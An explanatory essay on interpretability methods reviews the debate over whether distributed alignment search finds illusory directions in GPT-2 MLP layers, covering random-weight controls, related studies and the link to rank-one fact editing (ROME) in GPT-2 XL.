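Each search used several hundred pairs of sentences for training, and using more made little difference. In half the pairs, the base and source had the same two names, and in the other half all four names were different. The loss decreased as the logit rose, relative to the other name's, for the name the model should output if it had received the source's position signal.

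The dataset had 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, and the researchers reserved half of each for testing. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third. The two sentences in each test pair differed only in the order of the names, as in the John and Mary example.

They computed a third direction, the *gradient direction*, without DAS. For each sentence, they calculated which small change to the residual stream would most increase the difference between the Name Movers' attention scores for the two name positions. They averaged these changes over many sentences and the three heads, so that anything specific to particular names should cancel out, and scaled the average to length 1.

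A gradient normally describes only the effect of small changes, but this one should also hold for larger changes because the step from the residual stream to the attention scores is nearly linear. The exception is a normalisation that rescales the stream, and in practice the scale varies little between inputs. The gradient direction therefore estimates what the Name Movers read without searching for a patch that changes the answer, though it depends on the earlier work having identified the right heads.

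### The results

Makelov and colleagues patched all three directions, their rowspace and nullspace parts, and the complete activations at both sites.

| What the patch copies | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
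| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual direction, nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Gradient direction, rowspace part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Gradient direction, nullspace part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

For the MLP direction, the nullspace is that of W_out, so the 0% in the fourth row is guaranteed.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an equivalent in the residual stream, a direction that every later component ignores, and found none. As a substitute, they used the query matrices of the three Name Movers, which together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. In the lower rows of the table, "rowspace" means those 192 dimensions and "nullspace" means the other 576, which other heads may still read.

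### Why the MLP direction fails

Copying the whole MLP activation from source to base raises the model's confidence in the right name by 8%. If the layer helped pass on the position signal, the patch should have lowered that confidence. Yet copying just one direction from the same activation removes 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, which on a typical test sentence would take the odds from 27 to 1 down to about 6 to 1.

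Most of this effect disappears when the patch keeps only the rowspace part of the direction, which is the part the layer can pass on. The FLDD falls from 46.7% to 13.5%. The previous section showed that shortening the vector can itself cause such a fall, but that is not enough to explain this one. The rowspace part has length 0.75 and the nullspace part 0.65. In the favourable case described there, a good direction would keep 0.75², or 56%, of its effect even without rescaling, while this one keeps 29%.

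The same figures show roughly where the effect comes from. Patching along the full direction and patching along its rowspace part move the layer's output along the same line by different distances. If the log odds change in proportion to the distance, and the rowspace part was rescaled to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, then about 16% of the difference between source and base along the MLP direction comes from its rowspace part (0.29 × 0.56). The other 84% comes from variation that W_out discards. Without rescaling, the rowspace share would be 29%. In either case, the rowspace part is not perfectly dormant, but most of the patch's strength depends on variation that the layer would normally discard.

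The theory predicts that the strongest illusory direction is an equal mixture of a nullspace part and a rowspace part, each of length 0.71. A random direction in this space would typically have a nullspace part of length 0.87 and a rowspace part of length 0.50, because the nullspace takes up three quarters of the dimensions. The lengths in the direction DAS found are much closer to the predicted mixture than to those of a random direction.

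Makelov and colleagues also plotted how far the activations extend along each part. The sentences with the subject first separate well from those with the indirect object first along the nullspace part, but the values bunch together along the rowspace part and the two groups are much harder to tell apart.

Another plot shows how far the MLP's output extends along the gradient direction, which the Name Movers read. In a normal run, this depends only weakly on the order of the names. After the patch, the dependence is strong and reversed. Unlike the −8% in the table, this plot measures the layer's output directly, so later components cannot hide a change by compensating for it.

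W_out maps the MLP direction close to the residual direction, so the patch makes the MLP write along roughly the same direction as the S-Inhibition heads. The heads' own signal bypasses the MLP and remains in the residual stream, unchanged by the patch. The patched MLP adds an opposing signal, which helps explain why the patch weakens the model's preference but usually doesn't reverse it.

These results could also mean that the MLP contains two real position signals that cancel each other, so that patching one has a large effect and patching both has almost none. If the effects roughly add up, patching the rest of the MLP activation would have an FLDD of about −55%, which would nearly cancel the 46.7% from the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues accept that the whole-layer patch cannot rule this out. Some components of this circuit do work against each other, since two "negative" heads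 lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

They still think cancellation is less likely, because they doubt that models often contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Their account also predicts a direction like this in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components. They found such a direction, with an even stronger effect, after giving the layer random weights, as the next section describes.

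### Why the residual direction passes

The residual direction behaves differently in every one of these tests. Patching it gives an FLDD of 140.7%, so the model usually ends up preferring the wrong name. The rowspace part alone gives 127.5%, and copying the whole stream gives 123.6%. Unlike in the MLP, the site as a whole carries the signal and the direction keeps its effect when the patch removes the part that the Name Movers ignore. (Why a single direction should outdo the whole stream that contains it is a separate puzzle, which a later section takes up.)

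The FLDD of 123.6% for the whole stream is close to the result of the original circuit study. Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal in the S-Inhibition heads, and the logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, which is equivalent to an FLDD of 128%. The two experiments used different sentence templates and patched different places, so the agreement suggests that both change the same signal. Copying the entire stream gives an interchange accuracy of only 54.8% because the source and base have the same subject, so the token signal to avoid John is still there after the patch and works against the new position signal.

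The gradient direction gives a second estimate, which strongly resembles the residual direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.78 (an angle of 39 degrees), compared with around 0.03 for two random directions in the stream. The gradient direction has a smaller effect, with an FLDD of 111.5%. Makelov and colleagues suggest that this is because it accounts for only three heads, whereas DAS can also use the backup heads that read the stream later.

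Both directions lie mostly in the dimensions that the Name Movers read. The rowspace component is 91% as long as the full residual direction and 98% as long as the full gradient direction, compared with about 50% for a random direction. This is expected for the gradient direction, which the researchers computed from those heads, but it is better evidence for the residual direction, because DAS had no information about them. The activations also separate clearly by name order along both directions.

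To find the source of the signal, Makelov and colleagues projected the output of each head and MLP at the last token onto the residual direction. The S-Inhibition heads were the only heads whose contribution depended on the order of the names, and the layer 8 MLP did not write the signal. The components that write to the direction and those that read from it are therefore both known, and they are the ones the circuit study had identified by other means. Training DAS on only some of the S-Inhibition heads also produced similar directions.

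They then looked at passages of ordinary web text where the stream had unusually high or low values along the direction, and concluded that the direction's role extends beyond the templates. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it relies on selected examples.

### More dimensions and fewer names

One direction may be too few if the MLP stores position in a larger subspace, so Makelov and colleagues repeated both searches with 100 dimensions. In the MLP, the FLDD rose from 46.7% to 62% and interchange accuracy from 4.2% to 13%. In the residual stream, the FLDD reached 190% and interchange accuracy 89%.

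To test these larger subspaces, the researchers split each of the 100 basis vectors into its nullspace and rowspace parts and patched the space spanned by all the parts together. For the residual stream, they split the vectors using the query matrix of a single Name Mover, head 9.9. The test only adds dimensions to the subspace, so that the patch copies each part separately. This removes an illusory effect, as it did in the three-unit network. In the MLP, the effect fell to an FLDD of 17% and an accuracy of 2%. In the residual stream it hardly changed, at 200% and 86%. Rescaling cannot affect these results, because patching a whole subspace does not depend on the length of the separate parts.

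Overfitting was another possible explanation, since a search over thousands of dimensions might find an accidental feature of a few training sentences. The researchers trained DAS in every layer on a dataset with two names and one template. The resulting directions did much better on the training sentences than on new ones, so DAS can overfit when the data is this narrow.

But even then, DAS did not find strong directions everywhere. The effect was largest in layer 8 and high in the neighbouring layers, where some of the relevant heads are. Elsewhere it was above zero but small. Overfitting also cannot explain the MLP direction's 46.7%, which was measured on names and a template absent from the training set.

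### Is 4.2% a discovery?

Wu and colleagues object that DAS found nothing in the MLP. The MLP direction scores 4.2% on interchange accuracy, their preferred measure, while GPT-2 Small gets about 91.6% of the sentences right. They had seen interchange accuracies of around 85% in their own work on the Alpaca language model, even on data unlike the training set. They describe 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure". A researcher who used that standard would have rejected the MLP direction, so no illusion would have arisen.

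They also argue that FLDD can make a trivial effect look large. Suppose a model splits all its probability between two names, giving the right one 0.505, and a patch lowers this to 0.5025. The logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01, so the FLDD is 50% even though the probabilities barely change.

On a typical test sentence, GPT-2 Small gives the right name about 96% of the two names' combined probability. An FLDD of 46.7% would lower that share to about 85%, a substantial change even though the right name is still the more likely one.

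The example points to a different weakness in FLDD. The metric divides by the original logit difference before averaging over sentences, so a few sentences where that difference is close to zero could have a large influence on the average. For instance, if the original difference is 0.1, a patch that lowers it by 1.5 scores 1,500%. Reporting the absolute change in logit difference alongside the percentage would remove this worry.

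Makelov and colleagues defend FLDD by arguing that models spread their computation over several components, so changing one may not change the answer even if it matters. Here, four heads write the position signal and three main heads read it. They consider a component important if changing it consistently removes about half of the log odds, because changing three such components together would reverse the prediction. If the effects add up, two components at 46.7% each would fall just short of reversing it, and three would reach 140%.

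This seems a good answer to the claim that 4% means nothing, and the reply's own experiments support it. Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 and got about 0% accuracy every time, even for the S-Inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, which the reply finds matter most for the signal. Near-zero accuracy at a single component therefore does not show that it carries none of the signal. The whole residual stream gets only 54.8%, and it is fairer to compare the MLP direction's 4.2% with that figure than with the model's accuracy on the task.

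The objection still limits what the example can show about DAS in practice. DAS's developers would have read 4.2% as a negative result, and both sides agree that this is the right conclusion about the MLP. The MLP direction misleads people who judge patches by FLDD, or who take any consistent shift in the log odds as a sign that a component stores the variable.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the use of activation plots. They point out that neurons whose activations closely track a concept can have little or no effect on what the model does with that concept, so separation along a direction is not evidence of a causal role. This is true, but it does little to weaken Makelov and colleagues' argument, which requires that the nullspace part separates the sentences and has *no* effect on its own. The lack of effect follows from the definition of a nullspace. Calling the rowspace part dormant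 is partly a claim about how activations vary on normal inputs. A plot of those activations is appropriate evidence for that part of the claim, while the patches provide the evidence about effects.

### The reply's own search

Wu and colleagues ran their own experiments on the task using the original dataset code. They trained each direction on 200 pairs of sentences and tested it on an unseen template. They tried seven locations in each layer and reported only interchange accuracy.

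| Location (last token) | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering layer 8 | about 11% |
| Attention output of layer 8 | about 48% |
| Residual stream leaving layer 8 | about 70% |
| MLP hidden activations, layer 8 | about 4% |
| MLP input and output, all layers | about 0% |
| Any single attention head in layer 8 | about 0% |

These results closely match those of Makelov and colleagues at the two sites both groups tested. They also show that some of the signal comes from the S-Inhibition heads in layer 7 and is already in the residual stream when it enters layer 8. The attention heads of layer 8 add most of the rest.

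To see how much each head contributes, Wu and colleagues searched all the heads of layer 8 together, leaving out one at a time. Accuracy fell most without head 6 or head 10, the two that the circuit study had picked out. In layer 7, it fell most without head 9 or head 3, which also matches the circuit study. When they instead started with no layer 8 heads and added them, heads 6 and 10 together reached less than 20%, and accuracy kept rising as they added others. They concluded that the signal is spread over many heads. But interchange accuracy counts only reversed answers, and a head can contribute a good deal without reversing any, so the measure exaggerates how many heads are needed.

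The MLP figures, however, slightly favor the account of Makelov and colleagues. Accuracy is about 4% for the hidden activations but about 0% for the layer's output, one matrix multiplication later. If the hidden direction carried a signal that the MLP normally passes on, we would expect a search of the output to do equally well. Under their account, it should do worse, because W_out discards the variation that the illusory patch relies on. The difference is only four percentage points on a coarse measure, so repeating the comparison with logit differences would be more convincing.

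### Searching in bottlenecks

Makelov and colleagues recommend running methods like DAS at *activation bottlenecks*, especially the residual stream, and checking the results using more than their effect on the final answer.

A bottleneck is a place that information cannot bypass. The MLP in layer 8 isn't one, because the position signal can travel from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers without passing through it. The MLP may not carry the signal at all, and any direction there that changes the answer must do so by adding a new route beside the normal one. The residual stream after layer 8 includes every earlier update at that token. If the model has already computed the position signal there, the stream must contain it, and a patch replaces that signal instead of adding a second one.

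The conference version goes further and says that a direction at a full bottleneck cannot be both causal and dormant. That seems too strong. The hidden layer of the three-unit network is also a bottleneck, since the input can reach the output only through those three units. Yet unit 2 is dormant and the illusory direction works perfectly. A bottleneck guarantees that a real carrier exists, but the search may still miss it.

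Conditions are more favourable in the residual stream than in an MLP because later components together read every direction, so none is strictly disconnected. For a particular task, however, many directions may be close to disconnected. For example, the three Name Movers' queries do not depend on 576 of the 768 dimensions. The preprint's wording, that patches in the residual stream are "less prone to illusions", is easier to defend.

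The residual stream at one token is also a bottleneck only for that token, because later attention heads can still bring in information from elsewhere in the sentence. Wu and colleagues tested for such information by searching the 16 earlier tokens together in layer 7, just before most of the signal appears at the last token, and reached an accuracy of only 3%.

Searching the residual stream shows that a signal has arrived but not which component produced it. The MLP search was attractive because it seemed likely to identify that component. Makelov and colleagues needed a second step to do so, in which they measured which components write along the residual direction. That step would work equally well for a task that nobody has studied before. Their check on what reads the direction would be harder to repeat on such a task, because it used the query matrices of heads that the circuit study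 had already identified.

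## The same effect in a layer with random weights, and how common it should be

Makelov and colleagues relied partly on the original circuit study for their claim that the layer 8 MLP does not pass on name position. To rely on it less, they repeated the search in a layer that could not have learned anything about names.

Makelov and colleagues drew random weights and biases for an MLP and scaled them so that its outputs were about as large as the real layer's. Swapping this layer in for the real one might have made the model produce nonsense, so they kept the trained layer and ran the random one beside it on the same residual stream. Distributed alignment search (DAS) then looked for a direction in the random layer's hidden activations. For each patch, the researchers computed the random layer's output with and without the patch, and added only the difference to the stream:

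output = MLP(x) + [random MLP(x) with patch − random MLP(x) without patch]

When there is no patch, the bracket is zero and GPT-2 Small runs exactly as usual. Yet DAS found a direction in the random layer that reduced the logit difference by more than the 46.7% removed by the direction in the trained layer. The paper reports this comparison but gives no figure for the random layer.

The random layer contributes nothing to a normal run, so this direction can't be part of how the model passes on name position. The effect comes from the trained components around the layer. The S-Inhibition heads have already written the position signal to the residual stream, the random up-projection carries it into the hidden activations, and the Name Movers respond to anything written along the direction they read. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the trained MLP depends less on what the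 layer contains than on its location in the model.

A layer with no learned content does better than the trained layer, which removes the reason for believing that the trained layer carries a signal. The trained layer could still carry a real signal and also contain an illusory direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons, including ones that reinitialise a single block of a network. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analyses found responses to social emotion in a dead salmon.) Reporting results for several random draws, with their spread, would make the comparison firmer.

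### Searches in models that have learned nothing

The random layer was attached to a trained model, but other researchers have run DAS on models whose weights are all random, as Geiger and colleagues did with their small equality networks.

*Interpretability at Scale* reports a search for directions in an untrained copy of LLaMA-7B, the base model for Alpaca. The task was to answer "yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise, and the untrained model got almost nothing right. In its first layer, interchange accuracy ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. Some of the directions shifted probability towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two cases. The researchers also found directions that shifted it towards "dog" and "give".

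The accuracy of the direction learned in the untrained model fell to 0% in all the robustness checks, such as changing the price bounds. In the trained Alpaca, a direction learned on one pair of bounds scored 94% on that pair and 95% on a new one. This contrast is good evidence that the search found something real in Alpaca. The untrained model's direction also scored 0% in a second model with a different random seed, but this is less informative because there is no reason to expect two random networks to share directions.

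Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested DAS and six other ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. In one, the model must continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They used Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. For two of the tasks, they followed the one-billion-parameter model through training, and DAS had an effect at every checkpoint they tried, including the one from before training began. They plot the sizes of these effects as shading and don't give numbers.

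They do give numbers for a related control in trained models. They replaced the two correct answers with "dog" and "give" but divided the sentences the same way. No model has learned to predict "dog" after a singular subject, so any effect on this task comes from what the search can force the model to do. The table gives results for the one-billion-parameter model. "Effect" is how far a patch shifts the log odds from the base's answer to the source's, at the best token position in each layer, averaged over layers and tasks. "Selectivity" is the same average after subtracting the effect on the control.

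| Method of choosing the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe (a classifier trained on the activations) | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two classes' mean activations | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but its value in the second column is about two thirds lower and is below the probe's. DAS is the only one of the seven methods that uses the model's output to choose a direction, and Arora and colleagues attribute much of its advantage to this.

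These searches took place in the residual stream, the bottleneck where Makelov and colleagues recommend looking, yet DAS still produced behaviour that the model never learned. The direction for the control task may have been illusory, with one half that varies with the number of the subject and another that favours "dog" over "give". This is a guess, because Arora and colleagues did not split their directions into parts.

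In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation in DAS with flexible non-linear maps. They reached interchange accuracies above 80% on the equality task in random networks, and 100% on indirect object identification in randomly initialised Pythia models. They also proved that some such map will fit any network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions (roughly, that different inputs give different hidden states and that the later layers can produce every output). The proof does not carry over to linear maps, so it doesn't imply that an untrained model contains a single direction that works perfectly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps reached perfect accuracy as training progressed, which suggests that training affects how complex the map has to be. The accuracy score doesn't measure that complexity.

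### Why almost any layer in between should contain one

Makelov and colleagues argue that layer 8 is not special. Suppose one component writes a yes-or-no feature to the residual stream along a direction g, a later component reads it, and an MLP layer between them plays no part. They assume that g separates the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs, that overwriting the stream's component along g has the same effect as changing the feature in the input, and that g stays the same in all the layers between writer and reader. Name position seems to meet these assumptions, judging by the residual and gradient directions. An illusory direction in the MLP then requires two things.

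One is a hidden direction that W_out turns into g. The *pseudoinverse* of W_out, written W_out⁺, supplies it: it takes a desired output and returns the shortest hidden vector that produces it. For a layer that adds two numbers, it takes 1 to (½, ½). If W_out has full rank, meaning that its outputs can point in any of the stream's 768 directions, then

W_out (W_out⁺ g) = g

for every g. Makelov and colleagues checked the rank in all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small by plotting the 100 smallest singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions. A value of zero would mean that the layer could not write in some direction. The vast majority were well above zero.

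The illusion also requires a direction in the nullspace of W_out along which "yes" and "no" inputs differ. For this, the feature must remain detectable after a normalisation, the up-projection, the nonlinear function GELU, which maps most negative numbers to nearly zero, and a projection onto the nullspace. The first two steps are close to linear, and the up-projection spreads the residual stream over four times as many dimensions, which makes the classes easier to separate. GELU could make them harder to separate again by mapping different activations to similar values.

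To see whether it does, the researchers sampled groups of four tokens from web text. Let x be a token's hidden vector before GELU, and z the same vector after GELU and the projection. They compared two dot products:

(z₁ − z₂)·(z₃ − z₄) ≈ λ (x₁ − x₂)·(x₃ − x₄)

With 250,000 such groups per layer, a straight line accounted for about 80% or more of the variance in every layer except the first. Makelov and colleagues prove that if the relation held exactly for some positive λ, any two classes that a plane can separate before these steps would remain separable after them. The vector perpendicular to the best separating plane is a weighted sum of differences between examples. Using the same weights on the z vectors gives a new vector whose dot product with any difference between a "yes" and a "no" example is λ times the old one, so it is still positive.

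Random tokens from web text differ in many large ways, so an 80% fit could still miss a subtle feature such as the order of two names. Two further experiments partly address this. In the first, a linear regression on the hidden activations recovered the stream's component along a randomly chosen direction, explaining 71% of the variance on average. In the second, the researchers added or subtracted a small random vector and trained a classifier to tell which. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the vector was a tenth as long as a typical stream vector, 87% at a hundredth, 83% at a thousandth and 69% at a ten-thousandth. Both experiments used the whole hidden activation, so only the dot-product comparison tests the nullspace part on its own. Since the nullspace has three quarters of the dimensions, it probably holds more than a little of the information.

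The bigger gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish how strong the patch's effect will be. A classifier can use a tiny difference between two classes if it is consistent, but a patch can only move the activation in proportion to that difference. So the argument gives reason to expect a direction that pushes the output the right way, but perhaps weakly, and Makelov and colleagues allow for this.

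For a single pair of inputs, a short calculation that neither side gives shows how strong the effect can be. Let Δ be the difference between the source's and the base's hidden activations. Let w be the vector whose dot product with the hidden activation gives the layer's contribution to whatever the later heads read, treating that reading as linear. Patching along a unit vector v changes the reading by (v·Δ)(v·w), and the best choice of v, halfway between the directions of Δ and w, changes it by

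½ (|Δ| |w| + Δ·w)

Copying the whole activation changes the output by Δ·w. When the layer contributes nothing, Δ·w is zero, but the best direction still has an effect of ½|Δ||w|. The best direction has no effect only if Δ and w point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Over many pairs of inputs the effect will be smaller, because a single v has to work for all of them. A strong direction can exist whether or not the layer passes on the feature, so a researcher can't use its existence to tell which is the case.

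Makelov and colleagues cite earlier circuit studies as evidence that models often have this arrangement. In those studies, communicating components are often several layers apart, and most MLP layers do little for the task. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in only two tasks, so its prevalence is still mostly a prediction.

### Two signals that cancel

The algebra of the three-unit network also permits the rival reading of the trained MLP, in which two real position signals cancel. With d the disconnected direction and r the dormant one, take their sum and their difference, v₊ = (d + r)/√2 and v₋ = (d − r)/√2. Patching each one separately moves the activation by

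½ (d·Δ)(d + r) and ½ (d·Δ)(d − r)

The two patches change the output in opposite ways. Together they move the activation by (d·Δ)d, which doesn't change the output. Under this interpretation, the layer stores the feature twice, and a subspace patch uncouples the two copies.

Makelov and colleagues cite other heads that, like the negative heads in the name circuit, are known to work against other components. Anti-induction heads oppose the continuation of repeated patterns, and copy-suppression heads lower the score of words that other components are about to copy. Makelov and colleagues also see no general reason to prefer explanations in terms of components to ones in terms of subspaces.

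Their weakest argument against this reading is their doubt that strong signals would often cancel almost exactly. If the later heads respond linearly to the layer, the effects of patching v and of patching everything orthogonal to v always add up to the effect of patching the whole layer. When patching the whole layer has no effect, the two effects must cancel exactly for any v, so the cancellation doesn't require a coincidence in training.

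But the same arithmetic makes the rival reading, that the model built two signals, much less interesting. Every direction with an effect has a cancelling partner, in a random layer as much as in a trained one, so finding such a pair is no evidence for that reading. Two attention heads that oppose each other are different, because each computes its own attention pattern and some inputs will change one without the other. The components along v₊ and v₋ both follow d, and they can vary separately only when the activation varies along r, which by assumption it doesn't on the task's inputs. The two-signal reading would be much more plausible if someone found ordinary text on which the activation did vary along r and the model used the difference.

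If a working direction is found in every MLP layer between two communicating components, and all of these directions are genuine, then every such layer takes part in the task. This is hard to reconcile with circuits in which most layers do little. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this argument shows only that some of the directions must be illusory, and cannot determine whether the direction in any particular layer is.

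### Whose structure is it?

All of this treats the MLP layer as a unit, but redrawing the boundaries between components can change whether a patch counts as illusory, as in the rotated three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true explanation against which to call another one illusory. They defend the usual boundaries on the grounds that heads and MLP layers tend to do different jobs. That is a generalisation across tasks, and it doesn't settle the question for layer 8, because knocking out all the later MLPs together badly damaged the name circuit. The random-weight experiment depends much less on where the boundaries are drawn, because the researchers added that layer themselves, so it isn't part of GPT-2 Small's own mechanism however the model is divided.

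Wu and colleagues also expect such directions to be common, but they see this as "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" and as evidence of latent causal structure. The two sides therefore predict much the same search results, and the random layer helps to locate that structure. A working direction in the random layer is evidence that the feature is present in the residual stream and that later components respond to it. Those are real causal facts about GPT-2 Small, but they concern the stream and the heads that read it, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from them about what the MLP does.

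## Changing a fact in a layer that may not store it

MLP layers seem to matter more for recalling facts than for passing on name position, so a direction found in an MLP layer is easier to mistake for a stored fact. Makelov and colleagues looked for illusory directions in factual recall too, using GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They also connected subspace patching to a method that rewrites facts by changing a model's weights.

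### One direction for each pair of facts

The researchers took the first 1,000 entries of CounterFact, a dataset of facts with false alternatives, and kept those that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They then paired facts that share a relation, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome). They used five pairs from each of eight relations, for a total of 40.

For each pair, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a separate direction in an MLP layer's hidden activations. They searched at the last token of the subject, where earlier work had found that models retrieve the fact, and repeated the search in different layers. With the Eiffel Tower prompt as the base and the Colosseum prompt as the source, they trained the direction to raise the logit of "Rome" relative to that of "Paris".

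They plotted success rates by layer for three patches. Patching along the learned direction very often changed the answer to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they patched only the rowspace part of that direction. Copying the whole MLP activation made almost no difference to the two logits. The pattern is the same as in the name position task but stronger, since the MLP direction rarely reversed the answer in that task.

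The previous section showed that, for a single pair of inputs, the best direction lies halfway between Δ, the source activation minus the base activation, and w, the direction that most affects the answer. Since w lies in the rowspace, the nullspace part of the best direction comes entirely from Δ. This fits Makelov and colleagues' finding that the nullspace parts of their learned directions were consistently similar to Δ.

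Copying a layer's whole activation may change nothing even if the layer stores some of the model's information about the Eiffel Tower, because one MLP layer usually contributes little to recalling a fact. For this reason, researchers who trace facts often restore several neighbouring layers at once. The comparison does show that the layer's normal outputs for the two landmarks differ too little to change the answer, whereas patching one direction makes the layer produce an output that does change it.

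### Rank-one model editing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued that the model's middle MLP layers store facts. Part of their evidence came from *causal tracing*, a form of whole-state patching. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicted the correct answer, then restored clean activations and measured how much of the answer's probability was recovered.

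Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

They then tried to change facts directly in the weights with *rank-one model editing* (ROME). This method treats the down-projection W_out as a memory that returns a value when given a key.

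- The key k represents the subject. It is the MLP's hidden activation at the subject's last token, averaged over texts that begin with different random words.
- The value represents the new fact. It is an output vector, written t below because v already stands for a patching direction, that makes the model answer "Rome" when the layer produces it. Gradient descent finds t, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a".

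The edit replaces W_out with

W_out + abᵀ

where a is as long as a residual stream vector and b is as long as a hidden activation. For any hidden activation x, the edited layer adds (b·x)a to its old output. The vector a is what the edit adds, and b determines how strongly it responds to x. To make the layer return t for the key, ROME sets a = t − W_out k and chooses b so that b·k = 1.

The edits worked well. On 7,500 test cases from CounterFact, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one essentially every time, and did so on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing.

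Meng and colleagues also tried editing at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. They took the match between these results and those from causal tracing as confirmation that these MLP layers store the facts.

### The edit that disturbs the layer least

Many vectors b satisfy b·k = 1. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's choice is the one that adds the least variance to the layer's output, if hidden activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The variance of (b·x)a, summed over its entries, is |a|² bᵀΣb. Since a is fixed, the problem becomes

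minimise bᵀΣb subject to b·k = 1

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives Σb = λk for some number λ, and the constraint then determines its value:

b = Σ⁻¹k / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k)

In practice, Σ is the average of xxᵀ over ordinary text, so bᵀΣb is the average of (b·x)² on that text. The edit responds with full strength to the Eiffel Tower and as weakly as possible to everything else. This interpretation doesn't assume a normal distribution.

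For example, suppose a layer has two hidden units and one output. Let W_out = (1, 1), so that the layer adds its two activations, and let k = (3, 1). The layer outputs 4 for this key, and we want it to output 10, so a = 10 − 4 = 6. If the average squares of the two activations are 5 and 1 and the average of their product is 2, the formula gives b = (0.5, −0.5). The edited weights are (1, 1) + 6 × (0.5, −0.5) = (4, −2), and the new output is 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10.

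In this example, b lies in the nullspace of the original weights. The original layer gives the same output for both activations, but the edited layer gives different outputs. ROME's formula allows this because b depends only on k and Σ, not on W_out.

### From an edit to one direction

The edit's contribution, (b·x)a, resembles that of a patch along one direction, which adds a multiple of W_out v. An ordinary patch can't usually match it because v must have length 1, which limits the size of the change. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a closely related intervention in which v can have any length:

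x_new = x − (v·x)v

When v has length 1, this sets the component along v to zero. The constant is zero so that the intervention and the edit have the same average contribution under the assumed distribution. The intervention changes the layer's output by −(v·x) W_out v, and the aim is to make this change as close as possible to (b·x)a.

1. The two contributions must point the same way, so W_out v = αa for some number α. This fixes the rowspace part of v but not its nullspace part, so v = α W_out⁺a + u. Here W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse from the previous section, and u can be any vector in the nullspace.
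2. The intervention's contribution is now −α(v·x)a. It differs from the edit's by (b·x + αv·x)a, and the variance of this difference is |a|² (b + αv)ᵀΣ(b + αv).
3. To minimise this variance, αv should be close to −b. Since u is free, αu can cancel the nullspace part of b completely. What remains is the rowspace part of b plus α² W_out⁺a. A small α makes the second term small, and correlations between hidden units allow u to compensate for some of the first.

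Makelov and colleagues tried several values of α, and α² = 0.05 usually gave the best fit.

In the two-unit example, v = (−14.9, 15.1) nearly reproduces the edit. Its two entries add up to 0.2, so the intervention changes the output by −0.2(v·x) = 2.98x₁ − 3.02x₂, while the edit changes it by 3x₁ − 3x₂. For the key (3, 1), the intervention gives an output of 9.92 and the edit gives 10. The rowspace part of v is only (0.1, 0.1). Used alone, it changes the output from 4 to 3.92, so almost the whole effect depends on the nullspace part.

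The researchers made this comparison in GPT-2 XL, using ROME to give one fact in each pair the other's answer. They measured success by the *rewrite score*, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

In layers 20 to 35, the intervention closely matched ROME in its rewrite scores, the direction it responds to (v compared with b), and the variance it added to the layer's output. With the nullspace part of v removed, every rewrite score was below 0.001.

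This collapse partly follows from the way they fitted v. The rowspace part alone contributes −α²(W_out⁺a·x)a, which is weak when α² is about 0.05. But the fit would probably have favoured a larger α if the rowspace part could have reproduced the edit. The close match therefore indicates that ROME's b responds mainly to variation that the original W_out discards, or that can be predicted from the discarded variation.

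The match is closest in layers after both layer 15, where causal tracing peaked, and layer 18, where edits generalised best. The equivalence is therefore weaker evidence about ROME in the layers that Meng and colleagues recommended, and more useful for explaining why edits also work in later layers.

### From a patch to an edit

The opposite derivation is shorter. Let x_A and x_B be the hidden activations for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching from x_B into x_A along a unit vector v changes the layer's output by

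a = (v·x_B − v·x_A) W_out v

A rank-one edit makes exactly the same change as the patch at the Eiffel Tower token if it uses this vector as a and any b for which b·x_A = 1. The edited layer then adds (b·x_A)a = a at that token. Of all such edits, the one with b = Σ⁻¹x_A / (x_AᵀΣ⁻¹x_A) disturbs the layer least.

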